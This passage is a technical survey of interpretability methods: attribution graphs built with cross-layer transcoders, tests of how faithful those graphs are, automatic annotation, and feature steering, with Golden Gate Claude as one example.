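The weight from "IN" to "utions" has a low score because other parts of the model keep the probability of "utions" close to zero. It is about a thousandth as effective as the best weights from "IN", which promote plausible endings in capitals. Size is not always misleading, though, since the largest weights of a feature for Chinese text were also among its most helpful.

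For connections to features, the researchers recalculated the later feature's activation without the connecting weight, so that the measure would include inhibition. This method helped explain a feature that is active on line breaks in code. Attention brings the feature a similar signal on line breaks and other blank space, but strong negative weights from the blank-space tokens mostly keep it inactive on the other blank space. ERA and TWERA would assign little importance to those negative weights.

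Removing the least effective 70% of the weights raised the loss by only about 0.01, from 3.38. Removing 85% raised it by 0.07 but still left about 50 million weights, even though the model is very small. The researchers estimate that the most helpful 2.4% of weights provide 90% of the total benefit, but that is still about eight million weights, nearly three times the number of parameters in the original model. They doubt that a better measure of importance would help much, and think it is more promising to look for a different set of features in which fewer connections matter.

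Other researchers try to make the connections sparse during training. Turner and colleagues cite cross-layer transcoders in which each feature depends on only a few earlier ones, and language models in which most weights are zero. A replication of the work on sparse models, which they also cite, found that small, readable circuits could misrepresent how the model computes its answers.

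## Attribution graphs for a single prompt

An attribution graph describes the connections that carried activity on one particular prompt, including those that run through attention, whereas virtual weights describe connections that might matter on some prompt. Most of the graph's nodes are features, and the edge from one feature to another has a number that measures how much the first contributed to the second. Ameisen and colleagues developed the method for cross-layer transcoders in 2025 by extending Dunefsky and colleagues' method for tracing circuits in GPT-2.

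### The local replacement model

The method starts by building a replacement model, in which the CLT's reconstruction replaces each MLP's output and attention works as before. Ameisen and colleagues tested this on text samples whose next token their 18-layer model predicted correctly but with less than 80% confidence. With their largest CLT, which has 10 million features, the replacement model's top prediction matched the original's on 50% of the samples. The samples exclude tokens the original model got wrong or predicted correctly with at least 80% confidence, so the match rate on ordinary text could be higher or lower.

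A replacement that agrees half the time is a poor basis for explaining any one answer, and its errors build up from layer to layer. For the prompt under study, the researchers therefore make three changes:

- They add the reconstruction error back to each MLP output at each token, as a constant.
- They fix the attention patterns at their values in the original model.
- They fix the numbers by which the model rescales the residual stream before each layer reads it.

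This result is the local replacement model. Its activations and logits exactly match the original model's on this prompt. The only nonlinear step left is each feature's activation function, so the path from one feature's output to another feature's input involves only addition and multiplication by constants.

Adding the errors back guarantees the exact match, so the match is not evidence that the two models compute the answer in the same way. They could still behave differently once something inside them is changed. To compare their mechanisms, researchers have to make the same change in both models and check whether the effects are similar.

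### Nodes and edges

A graph has four types of node.

| Node | What it represents | Edges in | Edges out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token embedding | The vector the model starts with at one position | No | Yes |
| Feature | One feature active at one position | Yes | Yes |
| Error | What the CLT fails to rebuild of one MLP's output at one position | No | Yes |
| Output | The logit of a likely next token | Yes | No |

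The edge from a source feature s to a target t is

a_st = f_s Σ (d_s^ℓ · g_ℓ)

Here f_s is the source's activation and d_s^ℓ is the vector it writes to the MLP output at layer ℓ. The sum runs from the source's own layer to the one just before the target's. The vector g_ℓ holds the rates at which the target's input changes as the residual stream changes at the source's position and layer ℓ. It is

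g_ℓ = J_ℓ w_t

where w_t is the target's encoder vector and the matrix J_ℓ combines every route from the source's position to the target's, through the residual stream and through the frozen attention heads. For an embedding or error node, the node's own vector takes the place of the activation and decoder vectors.

A program finds these numbers by starting from w_t and running backward through the frozen model. One backward pass gives g at every earlier layer and position, and therefore all the edges into that target. A ten-token prompt with 88 active features per token, the average for the largest 18-layer dictionary, would need about 880 passes. For longer prompts, the program can start from the output and compute edges only for the features with the most influence so far.

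The edge formula is ordinary attribution with a feature's input in place of the model's output. Unlike ordinary attributions, edges are exact for the local replacement model, and the edges into a feature sum to its input before the activation function. If the path from source to target passes through no attention head, g_ℓ is w_t, and the edge equals the source's activation times the virtual weight.

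### Influence and pruning

Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. To decide which to keep, Ameisen and colleagues calculate how much each node influences the output along all routes. They take the absolute value of every edge and scale the edges into each node so that they add up to 1. Suppose a graph has one token, one error, two features and one output:

| Target | Edges in | After scaling |
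|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 | Token 3, error 1 | 0.75, 0.25 |
| Feature 2 | Feature 1 4, error 1 | 0.80, 0.20 |
| Output | Feature 1 −1, feature 2 3 | 0.25, 0.75 |

Feature 1 reaches the output directly, with strength 0.25, and through feature 2, with strength 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6, so its total influence is 0.85. Feature 2 has an influence of 0.75, the token about 0.64 and the error about 0.36.

If A is the matrix of scaled edges, with a row for each target and a column for each source, A² gives the strengths of all two-edge routes, A³ those of all three-edge routes, and so on. The influence matrix adds them up:

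B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)^−1 − I

where I is the identity matrix. The series ends because edges only run forward. When the graph has several output nodes, the program averages their rows of B, weighted by the tokens' probabilities.

Influence does not depend on whether an effect is positive or negative. In the example, feature 1 lowers the output directly and raises it through feature 2, and both routes add to its influence. A high influence therefore means that a node matters to the output, but not necessarily that it raises the output.

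Pruning removes nodes first and then edges. By default, it keeps the most influential nodes that together account for 80% of the total influence, and then the edges that account for 98% of the remaining influence. This typically leaves one in 10 nodes and one in 500 edges.

Two scores measure how much of a graph runs through errors. The replacement score is the share of influence that traces back to tokens, which is 0.64 in the example. The completeness score is the share of each node's input that does not come directly from errors, averaged over nodes and weighted by influence. In the example, that share is 100% for the output, 75% for feature 1 and 80% for feature 2, for a weighted average of 0.86. The completeness score penalizes errors less, because an error at the start of a long chain lowers only the share for the node it feeds.

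Pruned nodes count as errors in both scores, so the scores also measure the cost of a smaller graph. For the prompt "The International Advanced Security Group (IA", which the model completes with "SG", the results were:

| Share of influence kept | Nodes | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

### Grouping features into supernodes

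Many of the remaining features have nearly the same role. In one graph, three features respond to the word "digital" in different cases and contexts, but only the word's first letter, D, matters for that prompt. A researcher merges such features into a supernode and draws the final diagram with supernodes instead of features.

Grouping features partly makes up for dictionaries that divide concepts too finely. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature active on all of them. Each "say during" feature was active on only some of the prompts, and features in larger dictionaries were active on fewer.

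Grouping features is a matter of judgement. The researchers tried clustering them by their decoder vectors or by their edges, but no automatic method produced all the groups they needed. They also left out necessary but uninteresting parts of the computation, such as features for "this is a math problem", and did not measure how much of the model's behaviour their final diagrams explain.

### One prompt from start to finish

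The 18-layer model continues "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG", although the group is fictional. The tokenizer marks capitals separately, so the answer is a single token, and the graph traces back from that token's logit.

After pruning and grouping, the graph has three main paths to the answer. Features for "Digital" activate features that promote D as the first missing letter, features for "Analytics" activate features that promote A as the second, and features for "Group" activate features that promote G as the third. These letter features feed a "say DAG" feature and the logit, some of them through a "say DA_" feature. Each word's features also have a direct edge to the logit through attention heads alone. Other features indicate that the text is inside an acronym and that the N is already there.

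The word "National" has almost no influence in the graph. The researchers suspect that it mainly affects which tokens the attention heads attend to, which the method treats as fixed.

They tested the graph in the original model by holding attention patterns fixed and setting every feature in a group to the negative of its original value. Suppressing a word's features also suppressed the matching letter features. The "say DA_" group weakened when they suppressed either "Digital" or "Analytics", as the graph predicts. Suppressing the "say _A" group had little effect on the answer until they made the suppression five times as strong, perhaps because this group contains only one feature while the "say D_" group has six.

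These tests are less demanding than they look. With attention fixed, the effect of one feature on the next along a direct edge will almost certainly match the graph because both come from the same weights, so only the effects further along the chain test the graph. The researchers also chose, for each group, the range of layers where the intervention had the largest effect on the answer. The results support the graph's general outline but not its individual numbers.

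### How well graphs match the model

Attribution graphs built with CLTs score higher than those built with transcoders trained separately for each layer. On the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via", which the 18-layer model completes with "telephone", the replacement score was 0.61 with a CLT and 0.37 with per-layer transcoders of the same total size. Completeness was almost the same, at 0.80 and 0.78. Ameisen and colleagues also found that the CLT did better on average across 260 prompts.

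*Cross-Layer TopK* (Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports average scores of 0.617 for replacement and 0.902 for completeness over 100 prompts on Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba. The paper's CLT keeps the 360 strongest features on each token across all 36 layers, so it can use more features in layers that are hard to reconstruct. It still leaves 27% of the variance in the MLP outputs unexplained. The replacement score is close to the earlier 0.61, but the two are hardly comparable because the studies used different models, dictionaries and prompts.

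Both scores describe the graph, so researchers also need to check it against the original model. On 20 prompts, Ameisen and colleagues ablated every feature in the graph and measured how much the activations of later features changed. These changes had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the influence scores. Influence also predicted a feature's effect on the output better than the feature's direct edge to the output did, and activation strength was the worst predictor.

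Larger differences appeared when the researchers made the same change in the original model and the local replacement model. One layer later, the two responses pointed in similar directions, with a cosine of about 0.8, but the normalised squared error was already about 0.4. Over more layers, the directions drifted apart, and the sizes diverged much faster, especially with larger dictionaries. The researchers suspect the cause is the frozen rescaling, which stops the local replacement model from shrinking a growing disturbance as the original model can. A graph is therefore more reliable for identifying important features and nearby links than for predicting the size of an effect many layers away.

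The method fails altogether on some prompts. When Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a request for malware with some words scrambled, the model refused, but nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were errors, so they could not trace the refusal to its source. Graphs also omit inactive features, even when their inactivity explains the answer. For example, Claude has features for being unable to answer, and features for well-known people suppress them. To find such cases, the researchers compared prompts about a known person, such as Michael Jordan, with prompts about an invented "Michael Batkin".

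### What frozen attention leaves out

An attention head determines which tokens to attend to and copies information from them. Attribution graphs include the copying but treat the attention pattern as fixed, so they are uninformative when selecting the tokens is the main step in the computation.

One test prompt mentions visits to an Aunt Sally and then breaks off after "Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt". Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly adds "Sally". The graph has a strong edge from the earlier "Sally" to the answer, but it does not show why the model attended to that word rather than another. On a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph similarly traces the answer "B" to the letter B in the list of options, without showing how the model identified B as correct.

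Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, filled in part of this gap four months after the original method. Before a head turns its attention scores into shares, the score between two positions is a product of the residual stream at both:

score = x_qᵀ W x_k

Here x_q is the stream at the position that is looking (the query), x_k is the stream at the position it may look at (the key), and the matrix W belongs to the head. Replacing each stream with its dictionary features gives

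score = Σ_i Σ_j f_i f_j (d_iᵀ W d_j) + terms with biases and errors

Each term in the double sum corresponds to a pair of features, one at each position. With 100 active features at each position, there are 10,000 pairs, which the researchers sort by the size of their terms.

Researchers also need to know which attention heads carry a given edge. The number of possible routes through the heads between two transcoder features grows exponentially with the number of layers separating them. Kamath and colleagues avoid this by using SAEs on the residual stream at every layer, so that each edge crosses only one layer of heads. However, edges through MLPs are then no longer linear and may hold only for the prompt being studied.

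In the "Aunt Sally" example, the attention heads that copy the name respond to names in general and to names of aunts or uncles in particular. An earlier set of heads marks "Sally" as an aunt's name by matching first names with preceding titles. When the researchers suppressed the "name of aunt or uncle" features on "Sally", only as inputs to the copying heads' attention scores, the model stopped repeating the name and predicted common aunts' names instead. They had to do this in 3% to 10% of the model's heads, apparently because other heads compensate.

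For the multiple-choice question, the important heads attend to tokens with active "correct answer" features, and do so more strongly when the context requires a choice. What activates those features is still partly unknown, because error nodes hide the inputs from other tokens.

When the model is asked whether a banana is yellow, some attention heads attend from the colour to "banana" if the two fit, and others do so if they don't. Replacing "yellow" with "red" in the inputs to these heads' attention scores was enough to change the answer from yes to no. The same heads also helped check whether 18 + 5 = 23. The researchers had assumed that the model recalls the banana's colour and compares it with the stated one, but they found no clear evidence of this.

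The method explains a head's scores but not how the attention a token receives depends on the other tokens' scores. A token may receive the most attention because its score is high or because every other score is low, and researchers still have to look for the second case by hand. Some open tools had not adopted the method as of March 2026. *CLT-Forge* (2026), a library for training CLTs and drawing graphs, still freezes attention and lists this as a limitation.

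### Replications on open models

Several groups have rebuilt the method for open models. Lindsey, Nanda, McGrath and others at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Decode compared their results in *The Circuits Research Landscape* (2025). The graphs generally made sense, but some parts were missing and others were impossible to interpret. On GPT-2 and a small Llama model, cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) had higher replacement scores than per-layer transcoders, even with the same number of parameters, but the difference was not dramatic.

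Matching the model more closely did not always give a better graph. Training GPT-2 transcoders further to match the model's predictions reduced the mismatch by about 40%, but also slightly lowered the replacement score, from 0.723 to 0.705. It also helped to train a dictionary with five to ten times more active features than the final graph needs and let pruning remove the rest.

Lindsey and colleagues describe attribution graphs as execution traces. A graph can show how a model computes 57 + 39 but not directly how it adds any two numbers. Transcoders can also split patterns that span many inputs into separate features. Other researchers have found evidence that models represent numbers along a helix and add them using trigonometry, while graphs of the same task show separate lookup features. Both descriptions may predict the same answers, but only the helix shows how the numbers relate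 to one another.

The method also works on models that accept images. In *Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models*, Yang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) trained per-layer transcoders on Gemma-3-4B and added image patches as inputs to the graph. They found that features combining visual and verbal concepts appear only in the higher layers.

### Doubts about faithfulness

A transcoder can reproduce a layer's output using a different method from the layer. *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) shows this with a network that computes the absolute value of each entry in a list. A transcoder trained on varied inputs learned the same method as the network. When one input made up 5% of the training data, the transcoder also learned a feature that responds to that input and outputs the whole answer, a shortcut the network doesn't have. Memorising the input this way lowers the sparsity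 penalty because one feature can replace several.

Olah removed the memorised feature by also training the transcoder to respond to small changes in its input the way the original layer does. This preliminary result comes from a tiny network, but it suggests that researchers could train for faithfulness directly.

Another risk with CLTs is that their graphs can leave out steps the original model takes, because a CLT feature can write to many layers at once. Ameisen and colleagues give the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:" as an example. Per-layer transcoders show a chain of seven Copenhagen features, each activating the next, which the CLT merges into features in the first layer. On a prompt of this kind, the average path from input to output was 2.3 edges long with the CLT and 3.7 with per-layer transcoders. The shorter graph is much easier to read, but in the longer one, Copenhagen features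 activate a Denmark feature, and the two kinds then strengthen each other over several layers. If this also happens in the original model, the CLT graph leaves it out.

*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, presented at ICML 2026, argues that training rewards such shortcuts. The researchers built a two-layer network that takes two pairs of true-or-false inputs. The first layer checks whether the inputs in each pair differ, and the second checks whether this is true of both pairs. A CLT reproduced the output of both layers perfectly for all 16 possible inputs without using any second-layer features. Its first-layer features responded to particular combinations of inputs and produced the second layer's output directly. A graph made with this CLT would therefore show a single step, although the network takes two.

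Training favors the shortcut because an extra decoder vector adds less to the sparsity penalty than an extra feature does. The penalty usually depends on the norm of a feature's concatenated decoder vectors. If a feature writes vectors of equal norm to four layers, the concatenated vector has only twice the norm of each one.

Evidence from real language models is less direct. In GPT-2, the researchers' CLT had over three times as many active features in the first layer as in many later ones, while per-layer transcoders trained in the same way had a similar number in each layer. Zhuo and colleagues saw a similar tendency in Qwen3-8B, where the third layer had 13.8 active features per token, despite being easy to reconstruct, and the last layer had only 0.9. This pattern would occur if early features substitute for later ones, but also if the model maintains the same information across many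 layers.

The two kinds of graph can lead to different conclusions about the same behaviour. Gemma-2-2B can recite the MIT software licence, which contains a list of verbs whose last item is "sell". In the per-layer transcoder graph, the prediction of "sell" depends partly on general features for lists of present-tense verbs, which also work on an invented licence. The CLT graph has no such features and looks like pure memorisation. Steering with the verb features changed "sell" to "selling", which is good evidence that the model uses something like them. But nobody knows the model's true mechanism, and different teams trained the two dictionaries, so the CLT design may not be the only cause of the difference. A cautious researcher would compare both kinds of graph before concluding that a step is absent.

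### Automatic annotation

Labelling and grouping the features in one graph can take a researcher one to two hours. Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, used GPT-5 mini instead. The model first labels each feature in the usual way. It then groups the 50 most influential features into supernodes, assigns the others in batches, and merges or removes groups that add nothing. This costs about 5 cents for a graph of 40 to 80 features and 60 cents for one of about 585.

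The researchers compared the results with 15 graphs that people had annotated. In one test, a language model read a group's description and had to pick which of ten features belonged to the group. It succeeded 81% of the time when GPT-5 mini had grouped the top 50 features, 67% for the human groups, and 22% for random groups. In another test, which used texts that activate the features, the automatic and human groups both scored about 82%. The first test may favour the automatic groups because it uses the same sort of feature descriptions that GPT-5 mini had sorted. People may group features by their role in the graph, which those descriptions do not mention.

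A more practical test used 100 questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", where the model must first identify Texas. The program found a group for the intermediate state or country in 97 of them. Suppressing these groups made the right answer less likely, and doubling their activation made it more likely.

Patel and colleagues then annotated graphs for 1,000 Wikipedia snippets and had GPT-5.4 choose ten for them to review. Two of the ten were interesting. In one, the text said a highway begins to follow "the North", and features for rivers were active before the model wrote "Fork", the start of a river's name. The program ignores each feature's layer, position and edges, and its labels were too coarse to recover the known steps of addition. *ADAG* (2026) uses more of the graph, grouping MLP neurons by what they receive from the input and what they contribute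 to the output.

### Planning across model sizes

The river example suggests that a model may represent a word before writing it. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, used graphs to test when this amounts to planning. They count an internal representation as planning only if it causes the model both to write a particular word later and to write a context that suits the word. Being able to predict the word from the model's activity is not enough.

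The study covered five Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. It used per-layer transcoders, so the specific worry about CLTs skipping steps does not apply. The simplest task was to continue sentences like "Someone who handles financial records is". The model should write "an" because the next word is "accountant". The two smallest models always chose "a", and only the 14-billion-parameter model got more than 80% of the "an" cases right.

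In that model's graphs, features for "accountant" activate features that promote "an". Zeroing the planning features made "an" less likely on prompts the model had answered correctly. On prompts a model had answered incorrectly, multiplying their activations by five made "an" much more likely, even in the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. Neither change had much effect when the right answer was "a", which the models choose by default. Boosting random features did not help.

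The planning features might promote "an" directly rather than through intermediate features. To test this more strongly than the graph alone allows, Hanna and Ameisen repeated the interventions with all other features frozen. The effects were much weaker, so the intermediate features matter.

The larger Qwen-3 models showed much less planning in poetry. They start the second line of a couplet with little preparation, and near its end they attend back to the first line and copy features for its rhyme. Earlier work at Anthropic had found that Claude 3.5 Haiku represents the rhyming word in advance and builds the line towards it.

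To test for planning, the researchers replaced the rhyme features at the end of the first line with those of another rhyme. The larger models then ended the second line with the new rhyme about 40% of the time, compared with about 60% for rhymes without steering. But the steered model was about equally likely to finish with the new rhyme whether the earlier words of the second line had been written with or without steering. The rhyme features therefore influence the rhyming word but do not noticeably shape the words before it. The automatic search missed many rhyme features, so the results may understate what the models can do.

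Both tasks end in a single word, so the graph can be traced back from it. But a hidden goal may affect a whole answer without determining any one token. Hanna and Ameisen suggest starting the graph from a direction in the model's activity that represents an action, such as refusing a request. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) similarly traces graphs from a linear probe, a simple classifier that detects a concept in the model's activity. Graphs traced from the same probe on different prompts shared a core of features but varied outside that core.

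## Scaling, clamping and zeroing a feature

Attribution estimates how an output would change if a feature were weaker or absent, while steering changes the feature and lets the model continue from there. Most researchers follow the procedure of Templeton and colleagues, who used it mainly to test whether features have the effects expected from their dashboards, and secondarily to control a model.

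### The operation step by step

To set feature i to a value α at one token, a program does the following:

1. It runs the model up to the dictionary's layer and takes the activity x.
2. It encodes x to get the feature activations.
3. It decodes them to get x̂ and computes the error e = x − x̂.
4. It replaces f_i with α and leaves the other activations alone.
5. It decodes again and adds e back, which gives the edited activity x′.
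6. It continues the forward pass with x′ in place of x.

The activity before and after the edit is

x = b_dec + Σ_j f_j d_j + e

x′ = b_dec + Σ_{j≠i} f_j d_j + α d_i + e

Only the term for feature i differs, so subtracting the first line from the second gives

x′ = x + (α − f_i) d_i

The edit therefore moves the activity along a single direction, the feature's decoder vector. A program can make this change directly, without decoding the features or computing the reconstruction error. With a ReLU or JumpReLU dictionary, it needs only that feature's weights, but with a TopK dictionary it still has to encode all the features to tell whether feature i is active.

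The value α can be negative, although the encoder never produces a negative activation. A negative α reverses the sign of the feature's direction in the sum.

### Four ways to choose the new value

| Edit | New activation α | Change to x | Change if the feature is inactive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeroing | 0 | −f_i d_i | None |
| Multiplying by M | M f_i | (M − 1) f_i d_i | None |
| Clamping to α | α | (α − f_i) d_i | α d_i |
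| Adding c | f_i + c | c d_i | c d_i |

Zeroing or multiplying an inactive feature does nothing, because its activation is already zero. For example, doubling a feature for a bridge has no effect on a recipe that never activates it, but clamping can make the feature active on every word of the recipe.

Clamping and adding differ when a feature's activation varies from token to token. Suppose it is 0 on one token and 6 on another. Adding 4 gives 4 and 10, so the difference remains. Clamping to 4 sets both to 4, which lowers the second activation and removes the information about where the concept occurs. *Understanding the Repeat Curse in Large Language Models from a Feature Perspective* (2025) uses addition.

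Researchers don't use these terms consistently. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt, 2026) describes "clamping" as multiplying a feature's output by a coefficient and adding the result to the original output. By this definition, a coefficient of 0 changes nothing, −1 zeroes the feature and 2 triples it. An inactive feature stays inactive at any coefficient. Yet at a coefficient of 10, a sadness feature produced a sorrowful ending to the cheerful opening "Summer is the time of the year where I". Either the feature was already slightly active on that opening, or the software added a fixed amount rather than a multiple of the feature's output.

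### The worked example continued

In the worked example, x = (2.7, 0.6), the activations are 2, 0 and 1, and the gradient is g = (0.5, −1). The linear estimate of the output is g · x = 0.75. The shortcut gives these results.

| Edit | x′ | g · x′ |
|---|---|---|
| None | (2.7, 0.6) | 0.75 |
| Zero feature 3 | (2.1, −0.2) | 1.25 |
| Clamp feature 3 to 4 | (4.5, 3.0) | −0.75 |
| Clamp feature 3 to −1 | (1.5, −1.0) | 1.75 |
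| Zero feature 2 | (2.7, 0.6) | 0.75 |
| Clamp feature 2 to 1 | (2.7, 1.6) | −0.25 |

Zeroing feature 3 subtracts (0.6, 0.8), and clamping it to 4 adds three times that vector. Each unit of feature 3 lowers the estimate by 0.5, because d_3 · g = −0.5. Feature 2 had an attribution of zero, but switching it on lowers the estimate by 1.

These are still linear estimates, which may be far off for a large edit. For example, clamping feature 3 to a value of 4 adds a vector of length 3, which is longer than x (about 2.8).

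### Encoding the edited activity again

One might check an edit by running the encoder on the result. For the activity with feature 3 zeroed, the encoder gives

0.2 × 2.1 + 1 × (−0.2) − 0.14 = 0.08

Feature 3 is still slightly active because the edit removes its decoder vector, (0.6, 0.8), while its encoder uses a different vector, (0.2, 1). The inner product of the two is 0.92, so removing one unit of the decoder vector lowers the encoder's result from 1 to 0.08. This 0.08 is the sum of 0.4 from feature 1's contribution, −0.18 from the error and −0.14 from the bias.

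In general, before ReLU, an active feature encodes again to

f_i + (α − f_i)(w_i · d_i)

which equals α only if w_i · d_i = 1 or the edit changed nothing.

The other features can change too. When feature 3 is clamped to 4 and the result is encoded again, feature 3 has an activation of 3.76, feature 1 rises from 2 to 2.6, and feature 2, which was inactive, rises to 0.75. The clamp changes only one term of the sum, but the later layers receive only the vector x′ and respond to every feature direction it resembles. Steering one feature is therefore less selective than the equation suggests.

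### Why the error stays in

Without the error, the model would receive the reconstruction, which differs from its own activity even when nobody has edited a feature. In the worked example, the reconstruction (2.6, 0.8) gives an estimate of 0.5 instead of 0.75. Zeroing feature 3 and dropping the error gives (2, 0) and an estimate of 1. Someone comparing this with the original 0.75 would conclude that removing the feature raised the output by 0.25, when the correct figure is 0.5.

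Dictionaries for real models often reconstruct the activity much less accurately than this, so dropping the error at every token could do considerable damage. When the error is added back, an edit with α = f_i leaves the model unchanged. Jørgensen and Hansen also add it back, as do O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024) in *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*.

Steering also cannot change the reconstruction error. If one feature captures only part of a concept, the rest may be in the error or in other features, and zeroing that feature does not remove it. A model that still mentions the concept after the edit may be using what remains.

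### Token positions and layers

Templeton and colleagues clamped a feature at every token position in both the prompt and the answer. Jørgensen and Hansen did the same and included the start-of-text marker. This suits experiments on general behaviour because the feature stays active however long the answer is.

Editing a feature at one position, as in the ablations used to check attribution, tests only the effect of its activation there. The edit can still change later positions, because attention carries information forward from the edited token.

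The effect of steering also depends on the layer. Templeton and colleagues chose the middle of the model because they expected to find abstract features there. Ronge and colleagues had dictionaries for all 32 layers of Llama 3.1 8B and found that the middle layers offered the best compromise between impact and control. Steering tended to make the model's behaviour chaotic in early layers and to have little influence in late ones. This pattern is plausible because an early change passes through many more layers that can amplify it, but the finding is based on examples, not systematic measurements.

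Other researchers chose layers more for convenience. O'Brien and colleagues steered Phi-3 Mini, a small model from Microsoft, after its sixth layer because the dictionary there had by far the lowest training loss. Jørgensen and Hansen developed their method on layer 32 of Gemma-2-9B, then arbitrarily picked layer 17 to test whether it worked earlier in the model.

### Units of strength

A steering strength is hard to interpret without its unit. Templeton and colleagues measured strength in multiples of the feature's highest activation in the dictionary's training data. They typically tried values between −10 and 10, and the value needed for an interesting effect varied by feature. At about 100 times the maximum, in either direction, the model usually produced nonsense, such as one token repeated indefinitely. Later layers rescale the residual stream before processing it, so a vector that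 large probably leaves the rest of the stream too small to have much effect.

Interesting results usually required setting the feature to values outside its observed range. Templeton and colleagues suspect this is because they changed only one feature at a time, whereas in ordinary text a feature may be active together with several related ones. A feature changed alone would then have to be unusually strong to make up for their absence.

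Others set the activation directly. O'Brien and colleagues found that Phi-3 Mini's answers mostly began to change when they clamped a feature above 10. They tested candidate features at 12 on 250 questions and used 10 and 12 for their main experiments on refusal. Jørgensen and Hansen tried 20 values from 100 to 575 and chose the best one for each feature, whereas the benchmark they followed used one value for all features. The two ranges are not comparable because activation size depends on the model, layer and dictionary.

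*Interpretability without actionability* (2026) uses another unit, the feature's mean activation on true-positive cases, and clamps a group of hazard features to one or two times this mean.

Suppose feature 3 in the worked example has a maximum activation of 2 in the training data and a mean activation of 0.8 on relevant texts. Clamping it from 1 to 4 is a single intervention, but its strength can be stated in five ways.

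| Unit | Strength |
|---|---|
| Activation | 4 |
| Multiple of the maximum | 2 |
| Multiple of the mean on relevant texts | 5 |
| Multiple of the current activation | 4 |
| Ronge and colleagues' coefficient | 3 |

Even when coefficients are measured in the same unit, no single value works for every feature and prompt. Ronge and colleagues found that a coefficient of 2 on a coffee feature in layer 18 was enough to change the drink the model named as its favourite from a margarita to coffee. A feature for lists needed 5 on one prompt, and they used 15 on another. They used −20 to suppress a feature in layer 29 labelled "references to coffee". That feature is actually active on the letters "coff", and when it was suppressed, the model wrote about a "casket" at a funeral instead of a "coffin".

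A steering strength low enough to keep the text fluent may be too weak to have the intended effect. In later tests on Claude 3 Sonnet, Anthropic found no significant loss of capability at steering factors between −5 and 5, but this finding doesn't show how much each feature changed the answers.

### Golden Gate Claude

The best-known example of steering uses the Golden Gate Bridge feature of Claude 3 Sonnet. When Templeton and colleagues clamped it to 10 times its maximum activation, the model began to identify itself as the bridge. Clamping a feature for transport infrastructure, such as tunnels, ferries and bridges, to five times its maximum had a milder effect. The model's brief advice on getting to a grocery store down the street changed from "Walk" to "Walk across the bridge".

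For 24 hours in May 2024, Anthropic let the public talk to a version of Claude with the Golden Gate Bridge feature turned up. The model mentioned the bridge in reply to most questions, even unrelated ones. According to Anthropic's announcement, *Golden Gate Claude*, it answered a question about how to spend $10 by recommending driving across the bridge and paying the toll. Asked for a love story, it wrote about a car that longed to cross its beloved bridge on a foggy day.

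The demo did not use a hidden instruction to talk about the bridge, and Anthropic had not trained the model further. The only change was to the model's activity while it ran. (Whether this works better than an instruction is a separate question, covered in the next section.)

These results are good evidence that the feature's direction is connected with the bridge in the model's output as well as its input. Templeton and colleagues had interpreted the feature from text that activates it, then tested it on prompts where it was inactive. But they set its strength far outside the natural range, so the experiment shows what the direction does when it dominates the model's activity. The feature may usually contribute much less to a sentence about San Francisco.

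### The code-error feature

A more detailed test used a feature from the smallest of the three Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries, which has about a million features. The feature was active almost continuously after a misspelled variable, "rihgt", in a short Python function. It also responded to similar mistakes in C and Scheme, but not to spelling mistakes in English prose. It covers more than misspellings, since it also responded to division by zero and invalid input to a function. Templeton and colleagues suspect that many other features represent other kinds of error.

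They then steered with it in three ways:

- They clamped it to a large positive value on code without a bug, and the model invented an error message.
- They clamped it to a large negative value on code with a bug, and the model predicted the output that correct code would have produced.
- They kept the negative value and added the Python prompt for a new line of code, and the model rewrote the function without the bug.

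The last result was sensitive to the details of the prompt. Still, if the feature only made words about errors more likely, that would hardly explain why the model produced a corrected function. Together, the three results suggest that later layers use this direction to represent whether the code is faulty. Setting the feature to negative values reversed it instead of just removing it, so those experiments do not show how the model would behave with the feature at zero.

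Another feature in the same dictionary responds to functions that perform addition, including functions that do so by calling another function. When the researchers clamped it to be active on code that did not involve addition, the model behaved as if it had been asked to add.

### Cross-layer features and double counting

One edit is enough for an SAE feature because it writes to only one place in the model. Adding a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) feature's decoder vector at each of the many layers it writes to can count the same effect twice.

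Suppose a feature in layer 1 writes one unit to the MLP output of layer 2 and one to the MLP output of layer 3. In the original model, the layer 3 MLP produces its unit in response to the one from layer 2. If a researcher switches the feature on by adding both units during an ordinary forward pass, the layer 3 MLP still produces its own unit in response to the first. The residual stream then gains three units instead of two, and the excess could become large over many layers.

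Ameisen and colleagues avoid this with **constrained patching**. They first run the model without any edit and record each MLP output y_ℓ. For every layer ℓ in a chosen range, they then calculate

y′_ℓ = y_ℓ + (α − f_i) d_i^ℓ

and hold the MLP output at this value. In the example, the layer 3 MLP can no longer add a unit of its own, so the stream gains two units. After the last layer in the range, the MLPs respond normally, while the attention patterns stay fixed as they do in the graph.

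The range must end before the last layer, because an edit that fixed every MLP output could not show how the model responds. Ending it too early leaves out what the feature writes to later layers, while ending it late overwrites some of the feature's indirect effects. For example, an edit covering layers 1 to 5 may change a feature in layer 3, but that change cannot affect the MLP outputs of layers 4 and 5 because the edit fixes them.

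In the acronym graph from the previous section, the letter features that connect "Analytics" to the answer are in layer 13 and later. The effect of suppressing the "Analytics" features should therefore level off as the end of the layer range approaches layer 13, then shrink as the range extends to cover the letter features.

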